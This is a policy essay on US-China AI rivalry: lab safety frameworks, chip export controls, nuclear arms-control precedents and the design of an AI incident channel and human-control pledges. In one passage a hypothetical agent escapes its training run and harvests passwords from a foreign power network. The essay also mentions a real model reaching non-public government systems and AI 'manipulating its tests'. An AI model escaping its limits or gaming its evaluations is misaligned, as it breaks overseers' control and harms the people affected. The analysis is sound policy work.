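Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar conditions. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate. In February 2026 it went further, separating the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made some measures depend on whether other developers took similar ones.

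There is a good case for such clauses. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint protects few people, because attackers can use the other model. A company is also unlikely to keep a promise that would put it out of business, so an honest conditional promise may be worth more than an absolute one that nobody believes. The clause can also discourage rivals from cutting corners, since they can expect others to respond and leave them with no lasting lead.

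When rivals all make such promises, they can lead one another to keep lowering their safeguards. Suppose two companies both have safeguards at level 10 on an invented scale. Each promises to stay one level above its rival if the rival falls short. Neither can see the other's safeguards, and each underestimates them by two levels. Each therefore believes its rival is at 8 and lowers its own safeguards to 9. Next time, each believes the other is at 7 and drops to 8. Both lose a level in every round, although neither ever has weaker safeguards than the other.

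The fall would not begin if each company underestimated its rival's safeguards by less than the one-level margin. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts is therefore its most useful condition, and outside evidence about rivals' safeguards would make it stronger. Even with the margin, one careless company can weaken the safeguards of all the others. If its safeguards fall to level 3, every other company may relax to level 4.

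The test of overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because each company can argue that its own step adds little to an existing danger. Several companies can pass the test one after another while the total risk grows. Each company also decides for itself whether it passes. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out OpenAI's clause, and the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The post also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models at the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to that level.

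A safer design has a minimum that never lapses and extra precautions that depend on what rivals do. Law can supply part of the minimum. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI has less freedom to relax these legal duties than its voluntary promises. But it applies the framework's risk procedures mainly to models it has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

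Companies can also use a condition to raise standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's capabilities relative to people, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and that shared rules would let each laboratory know what its rivals must do. The proposal does not specify the first limit or how developers would pass it, so nobody can yet tell how demanding it would be.

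### Whether a lead is a safeguard

American officials often describe their country's lead as protection in itself. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead can also allow a country to take precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' formula linking lead and safety.

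OpenAI's monitoring gives a rough idea of how long a leading developer could keep up such a precaution before its rival caught up. If monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a fixed supply of chips can do only 1/1.2, or 83%, of the work it did before. Suppose the leader's whole effort slows in the same proportion while its rival continues at full speed. In a year, the leader would make 10 months' progress at its old rate and the rival would make 12, so the lead would shrink by two months. A nine-month lead, at the upper end of recent estimates, would last four and a half years, and a four-month lead would last two years.

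Heavier precautions would use up the lead much sooner. A developer that spent half its effort on safety would make six months' progress each year and lose a nine-month lead in 18 months. These estimates assume that progress depends only on computing power and that the rival cannot copy the leader. Even so, they suggest that the present lead is long enough for serious monitoring but too short for a long one-sided slowdown.

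The lead is a safeguard only if the leader uses it in this way, because being ahead does not prevent the leader's own accidents. A lead is also hard to keep. CNAS (2018) summarised an article that cast doubt on whether any country could hold an uncontested advantage, because commercial research spreads quickly across borders.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls are meant to preserve the lead by slowing the rival. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier.

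These rules still let a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia processor rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in mid-November to close this gap. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the rule as focused on sales to data centres run by third parties.

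The rule also extends licensing to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said the rule would take effect in 90 days, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) said it took effect on 19 November.

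Supporters argue that chips are a good point of control because a frontier model needs huge numbers of them and few companies can make the best ones. If controls delay a rival by six months, the leader has six more months to test its models and improve its defences. Controls also make it harder for a hostile army to use American technology against the United States. The same reasoning supports closing the rental gap, since a developer can train the same model on rented chips.

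Critics reply that controls encourage the rival to build its own chip industry. Bessent himself reported few Chinese orders for the H200, as companies "try to build out their own chip stack", though he thought they were probably many years behind. The weak orders fit the critics' argument but do not prove it, because China made chip self-sufficiency a national aim in 2015, long before the broad controls. If Bessent is right, the controls may slow China for years, but every buyer that switches to Chinese chips reduces Washington's future influence.

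The other objection is that controls increase the rival's fear. Beijing can easily read them as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, and in Stafford and colleagues' model a hostile laggard that still has a chance may gamble. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chip controls among the main disputes between the two countries. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new rule as a test of the two countries' fragile détente. Yet Trump and Xi met on 19 November, days after the announcement, and agreed that people should be involved in major military decisions. So the controls did not prevent all cooperation, at least in the short term.

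Export controls protect a country from a rival's progress but not from its own mistakes. They reduce downside risk only if the leader uses the extra time for safety and the rival does not respond by rushing. The United States could make a rushed response less likely by saying what China would have to do for the controls to end. The controls also burden buyers in countries outside the rivalry, such as Indonesia and Brazil, who now depend on American licences.

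### Locks for a rival's weapons

A country can also reduce its own risk by making its rival safer. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the correct code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, and in December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to adopt them too, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that killed millions of Americans.

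In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States helped some nuclear powers in this way but not others.

| Country and period | What the United States shared | What it withheld, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The basic design of the locks | Details of its own weapons, which the Soviets did not need in order to copy the idea |
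| China, 1990s | Some work between laboratories on guarding nuclear material | Help with PALs, because newer locks were closely tied to warhead design and suspicion of spying was growing |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites | PALs, because of legal limits and fear of revealing weapon secrets |
| Russia, from 1994 | Years of joint work on securing nuclear material | Secrets of warhead design |

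Ding argues that the complexity of the technology helps explain these differences. A shared interest in preventing accidents cannot explain them, because the United States had that interest in every case. Engineers can copy a simple lock from a description, but a complex system requires tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Passing it on takes long contact between experts, which reveals more secrets and requires more trust. American and Russian scientists had built that trust in the 1990s, but American and Chinese scientists lost much of theirs when accusations of spying grew.

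The recipient may also refuse help. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A helper can avoid this problem by sharing a design that the rival's engineers can examine and build themselves. For AI, this is a reason to share a published testing method rather than supply a finished monitoring program.

Four cases are too few to show how much complexity matters compared with politics, especially since relations with Russia were unusually good in the 1990s. Ding's findings still suggest starting with help that can be explained in a few pages. If a government waits until its safety technology is sophisticated, the technology may be too closely tied to secrets to share.

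### Sorting AI safety research by what it leaks

Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the technology's power than a lock was. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which research rivals can share at an acceptable risk. It covers whether cooperation would advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets or create a chance for sabotage.

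| Research area | Capability it could leak | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Very little, because they record what all sides already know | A country may push standards that favour its own companies |
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | Usually little, because it checks an existing claim | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may build in a way to cheat |
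| Infrastructure, such as shared software or computing power | Some, because others can reuse it to build stronger models | Tampering, and misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluations, especially of dangerous abilities | Potentially a lot, because methods that reveal a model's full ability can also improve it | Tests may expose military secrets or give a partner access to the model |

Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols and verification the easier areas for cooperation, but they do not rule out the other two because the risk varies within each area. Testing a model for biased answers reveals no weapon secrets, while testing its hacking ability may require detailed knowledge of a country's networks. Testing methods can also help improve models. Testers told models to "think step by step" to get better answers, and this instruction later became part of how some developers made models reason.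 The exchange of testing practice between Washington and Beijing therefore needs limits on which tests it covers.

Rivals can also cooperate on protecting model weights. Bucknall and colleagues propose common technical standards, like those countries already share for encryption. Each developer would apply the standards in its own way, and each side would keep its security arrangements secret. Better security would help protect each side from criminals who might steal the other's model, but it would also make it harder for the rivals to steal from each other.

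Bucknall and colleagues suggest limiting sabotage by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find hidden weaknesses. The sorting of research relies on expert reasoning about what each kind involves and does not estimate how much safety the research would add. A joint definition of an incident is easy to share, but it can prevent accidents only if companies use it to report and fix failures.

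### Whether safer rivals race faster

One objection to helping a rival make a technology safer is risk compensation, meaning that the rival may then use the technology more. The history of permissive action links (PALs), which are locks on nuclear weapons, gives this objection some support. The United States put the first PALs on weapons it kept with allied forces in Europe, where members of Congress had worried that American custody was weak. By making those weapons harder to misuse, the locks also made it easier to leave them there.

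Whether the help backfires depends on how much safer each use becomes and how much more often the rival uses the technology. The expected number of accidents is the chance of an accident per use multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose the help cuts that chance from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A rival that used the technology 100 times a year could expect 0.4 accidents a year before the help and 0.1 after it. It would have to use the technology more than 400 times a year to expect more accidents than it did before the help. If the help cut the chance only to 3 in 1,000, 134 uses a year would be enough.

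Small safety improvements are the riskiest to offer, as in Stafford and colleagues' example of a partial safety gain. The risk also depends on the type of help. A method that makes an autonomous weapon more reliable gives commanders a reason to use it more, whereas a lock against unauthorised use gives them no new military ability.

The calculation counts only accidents, so it leaves out the harm a rival may do on purpose with a technology that works. A government might reasonably help a rival prevent unauthorised nuclear launches but refuse to help improve the aim of the rival's missiles, even if better aim meant fewer mistaken strikes.

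## Agreeing on warnings and human control between rivals

A government that has taken every precaution on its own can still have an accident that its rival mistakes for an attack. Both governments have to work together to prevent that mistake. Some agreements between enemies have lasted for decades with little or no inspection, because each side gained from keeping them whether or not it trusted the other.

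### Why some agreements need no inspectors

An agreement needs inspection when a party could gain by breaking it in secret. A hidden missile is still useful, so a limit on missiles gives each side a reason to cheat. A government that stops answering a hotline gains very little, and its rival notices at the next call.

A promise to warn a rival about accidents is harder to keep, because a warning is embarrassing and may reveal secrets. Let c be that cost. Let p be the chance that the rival retaliates by mistake if it hears nothing, q the chance that it does so after a warning, and H the harm that retaliation would cause. A government gains by sending the warning if

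(p − q)H > c

Suppose H is 1,000 and c is 10. If the rival is likely to notice the accident, p might be 5% and q 1%, so the warning is worth 40, which is more than c, and the government sends it. If the rival would probably never notice, p might be only 0.5%. Even a perfectly convincing warning is then worth 5, which is less than c, so the government keeps quiet.

A self-interested government therefore warns its rival about accidents the rival would discover anyway, but rarely about accidents it could hide. For example, the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

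### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It used teleprinters because leaders talking by telephone can misunderstand each other or say things they regret. Each government had to maintain the equipment on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

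The two governments first made serious use of the line in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American surveillance ship. President Johnson used the line to explain that the American carrier aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

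The message about the Liberty removed one plausible cause of a clash, though nobody can show that Soviet forces would otherwise have reacted. Kosygin's threat shows that a hotline also makes hostile intentions clearer.

### Warnings of nuclear accidents

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to keep improving its own protection against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to tell the other:

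- immediately, about any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war;
- immediately, if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or interference that could create such a risk;
- in advance, about any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so the most important of these duties has never been tested in practice. Under the duty to report false alarms, each side decided for itself whether an alarm could create a risk of war. In November 1979 training data entered the live American warning system, which then showed a large Soviet attack. Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but either side could conclude that an error corrected within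 minutes needed no report.

Launch notices worked better because a launch is a plain fact. A 1988 agreement extended them to every flight of a long-range ballistic missile, with at least 24 hours' warning. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the treaty that limited and inspected both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but promised to keep sending launch notices. China has no such agreement with the United States, but gave it some warning before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Governments evidently consider the notices worth sending even when relations are bad, though this is weaker evidence that the notices have prevented a war.

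### Rules for navies

American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships two days in a row, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains and pilots to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and refrain from simulating attacks or shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. It set no minimum distance between ships. The two navies agreed to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas and to meet every year to review complaints.

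A captain could see immediately whether the other ship was following these rules, and could retaliate the next day if it wasn't. Breaking the rules also endangered the offender's own crew. Naval officers who understood the manoeuvres met privately each year, so a complaint did not have to become a public quarrel.

In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the drop. But relations worsened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the navies still met nearly every year. The agreement could not settle disputes about where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed.

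In 1998 the United States and China signed a weaker agreement that provided for consultation but gave crews no detailed rules. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first commitment on AI between the leaders of the United States and China, and each government included it in its own account of the meeting.

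In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi announced new channels for consultation, though DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called their promise uncertain. Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

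The two leaders then met in Washington. Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi seemed to disagree. *Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit as Trump resists curbs* (2026), from The Business Times, reported that he wanted AI kept under human control.

The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical but differ in two details. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House also wrote "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to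 set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted the new term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence".

The difference could matter in a crisis. If an official took the American term in its usual sense of AI far beyond human ability, they would not think it covered an ordinary AI agent that broke into a power company.

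China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said the ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary listed neither subject, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out.

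Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", and that Trump called for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Neither leader mentions military decisions in this account, and there is no sign that the November dialogue took place. A shorter version that Xinhua released earlier that evening has "safety risks" instead of "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so negotiators working in English could easily think they were discussing different problems.

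Bessent may still be right despite the omission, since governments leave things out of such accounts, and Beijing may think Xi's general phrase covers armies too. But an official's recollection on television binds China much less than a sentence China has published.

| Commitment | Chinese text | American source | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Yes | Written | Any account of what control requires |
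| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes | Written | A published agenda |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | Written | Trigger, deadline, staff and follow-up |
| Exchange of testing methods (November 2026) | No | Speech | Chinese confirmation |
| People involved in military decisions (November 2026) | Only Xi's general words on human control | Television interview | Chinese confirmation and a definition |

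*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. Trump and Xi could put it in writing in mid-December, when AsiaOne expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Designing an incident channel

Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. A technical fault could therefore look like an attack. The table compares a vague channel, close to what the governments have published, with an invented example of a specific one.

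| Choice | Vague design | Specific design |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | A "serious" AI incident | An AI agent enters a computer in the other country without permission, or its developer loses control of it on outside networks |
| Deadline | "Promptly" | The developer tells its government within one hour of finding out, and the government sends a first message within two more |
| Who answers | Officials to be named later | Duty officers, day and night, who can reach cyber defenders and military commanders |
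| What a sender may withhold | Anything | The model's weights, design and abilities, but not the times, the network addresses or whether the agent is still running |
| What follows | Consultation | A reply within an hour, updates every six hours and a closing report within 30 days |

The trigger for an alert should be something an engineer can observe. An engineer can see from a log that an agent entered a foreign network, whereas damage often takes days to establish and intent may never become clear. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests watching for earlier signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating its tests. Wagman wants these signs to trigger a slowdown, which would need a way to check compliance. They would work badly as triggers for an alert, because a government that reported them would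 reveal how advanced its models were. Events that cross a border are better triggers to start with, since the other side may discover them anyway.

A trigger can also be too sensitive. If each side sent 50 alerts a day, the duty officers would soon stop reading them. Minor events could go into a monthly summary.

A short deadline means officials must send the first message before anyone knows all the facts. They will resist this because an early message may turn out to be wrong. The agreement can help by stating that sending a first message is not an admission of fault and that the sender may correct it later.

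Who answers a hotline may matter more than the technology. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides opened the case that holds his nuclear command equipment. Calls can also go unanswered for political reasons. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An incident channel should therefore connect technical staff who exchange test messages every day, so that using it needs no political decision.

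Governments will share more if they can protect their secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information. To expel an AI intruder, a defender needs to know where it came from and when, but usually doesn't need to know how its developer trained it.

### One incident under both designs

Suppose an American laboratory is training an agent to find flaws in software. The agent escapes through a misconfigured connection and enters the network of a Chinese electricity company, where it collects passwords that might help with its task. In a partly similar case in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports.

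At 3 a.m. the laboratory notices the unusual traffic and stops the training run, but it cannot tell whether the agent left programs running elsewhere. At 5 a.m. Chinese engineers find an intruder in the electricity network and trace it to American servers. The two countries are in a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese commanders will decide at 8 a.m. whether to respond.

Under the vague design, the laboratory's lawyers ask whether the incident is "serious". The lights are still on and nobody has been hurt, so they decide to investigate first. Officials in Washington hear about it that evening and spend the night arguing about whether a training accident belongs in the channel. By the time their message arrives, Chinese commanders have treated the intrusion as preparation for an attack and broken into American networks in return. The message's explanation is true, but it looks like an excuse because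 it comes after China discovered the intrusion.

Under the specific design, nobody has to judge how serious the incident is. The laboratory reports it to its government by 4 a.m., and the government sends the times and network addresses by 6 a.m. Chinese engineers compare them with their own logs and block the agent. The commanders have a plausible innocent explanation two hours before they must decide.

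The defender may still not believe a warning, because an attacker could send a false one to make a real operation look like an accident. Suppose that of 1,000 such intrusions, 100 are accidents and 900 are attacks. Under the specific design, the responsible government reports 90% of the accidents, and attackers send a false warning in 2% of their operations. That produces 90 honest warnings and 18 false ones, so an intrusion that comes with a warning has an 83% chance of being an accident. Without any channel, the defender would put the chance at 10%.

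The absence of a warning also becomes evidence of an attack. Only 10 accidents come without a warning, compared with 882 attacks, so an intrusion without one has about a 1% chance of being an accident. A reliable channel therefore makes unreported accidents more dangerous, and a country that joins one has to make sure that its laboratories notice when an agent escapes. A country that receives a warning should keep its defences up and use the warning only to decide whether to retaliate.

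### What human control would require

Bessent gave two versions of the military pledge in the same interview. In the first, people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a commander could approve an operation and then let software choose every target.

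Human involvement can mean approving each shot, watching the system with the power to stop it, setting limits in advance, or ordering the whole operation. Fast attacks make the stricter meanings hard to apply. A missile 27 kilometres from a ship, travelling at 900 metres a second, arrives in 30 seconds. If the ship's defences need 20 seconds to work, a sailor has 10 seconds to decide, which is enough time to press a button but not to check whether the computer has identified the target correctly.

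Slower decisions can also be rushed when there are many of them. An officer who must approve 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each. A useful pledge would therefore specify what the person must know, how long they must have, and whether they can realistically refuse. For defence against incoming missiles, where such review is impossible, the two sides could accept limits that a commander sets beforehand.

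Existing policies leave plenty of room for disagreement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. A weapon would qualify only if, among other things, people had no control over it throughout its task and no way to stop it. Both governments could therefore sign a promise of human involvement without changing any weapon they were likely to build.

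The pledge is also hard to check. The same drone can wait for approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that its owner can change in minutes. An inspector who examined the drone in peacetime would therefore learn little about how it would operate in war. An opponent can see the attack, but not whether a person authorised it. Naval officers could check compliance with the 1972 agreement much more easily, because they could see when a ship came too close.

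The nuclear commitment is more likely to hold without checks, because launch decisions are extremely rare and no leader wants to hand this power to a machine or a subordinate. But the commitment covers only the decision, not the information behind it. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack is formally in control but depends heavily on the system being right. The two governments could extend the commitment by promising to confirm any such warning with a separate sensor that does not rely on AI.

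In conventional war each side gains by acting faster, so a pledge alone gives little reason for restraint. It may still help officers who want to keep people involved in decisions, since they can cite their own leader's promise. An incident channel would be of more practical use, because a government could ask its rival whether a person had ordered an unexplained drone attack. The rival could say that no one had and recall the drone before the fighting spread.

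### Whether talks reward bad faith

Critics of such talks argue that a government can use them to look responsible while it races ahead. It can also treat the talks as a favour that it can withdraw. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. If Washington makes concessions to get a channel reopened, Beijing learns that it can win concessions by closing one. Talks may also persuade the public that governments have dealt with a danger when they have only discussed it.

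The usual reply is that these agreements don't depend on good faith. Wagman argues that the two countries need to agree only about catastrophes that neither wants, and can leave aside their disputes about privacy, censorship and military use. A government can also limit its losses by refusing to make concessions elsewhere in exchange for a channel, and by keeping its own defences. Washington refused such concessions in September when it kept chip controls out of its proposal. If China stops answering, the United States is no worse off than it was without a channel, provided it hasn't come to rely on it.

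That reply is convincing for an incident channel, which needs only a small staff and some agreed forms. It is weaker for the pledge on human control, because an armed force that slowed its weapons in the belief that the other side had done the same could lose battles if it was wrong. For now, governments should rely on that pledge only where they would keep people in charge anyway, as with nuclear launches.

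## Agreeing to slow down and checking that rivals comply

Unlike a hotline, a limit on the speed or scale of AI development needs inspectors, because a country that secretly exceeds the limit could gain a large lead over one that respects it. The country that complied might find out too late, since a data centre training a forbidden model looks from the outside like one serving customers. Governments are therefore unlikely to accept a limit they cannot check, but checking requires each side to let the other inspect sites it would rather keep secret.

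### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this problem to explain why states seldom limit their weapons, although arming is expensive for everyone. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a war. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also discover how to attack it. An agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating without putting the inspected country in danger, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

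Their model shows how much detection an agreement requires. In each period a country can secretly try to build a banned weapon at a cost k, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Let S be the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and let G be the country's gain from having the weapon, compared with its position if the agreement collapsed. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can hold if

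[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the rival must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If spies and satellites can do that, the agreement needs no inspectors. If they detect only a tenth, inspectors have to raise the rate to a third, and the country must decide whether it can accept what the inspectors would learn.

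Iraq faced this choice in the 1990s. According to Coe and Vaynman, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. So the inspections never reassured the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust German promises without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count.

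The theory is less able to explain why the same rivals accept inspectors in one decade and refuse them in another. In a later book, Vaynman adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make a state willing to risk accepting them.

AI is a difficult case. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that limits are hardest to agree on when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors then need extensive access to check compliance, and that access also reveals other information. New monitoring technology can help or hurt. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests asking whether the technology lets a state watch its rival from afar, whether the inspected side can control what the technology reveals, and whether it makes hiding easier.

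Countries may also gain less from restraint in AI than they did with nuclear weapons. The security publication War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly does not have that reason to stop.

### A ban without inspectors and a treaty with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The Soviets hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian drug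 and vaccine research.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

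Later attempts to add inspections faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so an inspector would have to examine the work closely to tell which it was for. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would endanger defence research and company secrets while catching few cheats.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of 2,692 of them by 1991. The hardest place to check was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which made a legal missile that closely resembled a banned one. American inspectors stayed at the factory's gate for 13 years without touring the inside. They measured large shipments and could X-ray part of a missile inside its container,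 which let them check whether banned missiles were leaving the factory while learning little else about it. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a plant in Utah.

In AI, as in biology, the same equipment serves both harmless and dangerous purposes. But a frontier model requires a vast number of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

### What AI workers asked for in July 2026

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for an immediate slowdown. "Automated" refers to AI systems that do AI research, which the signatories feared could speed up progress beyond human control.

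On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The list later grew to 1,386 names, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was missing.

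Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so the petition was not purely a revolt by employees against their managers.

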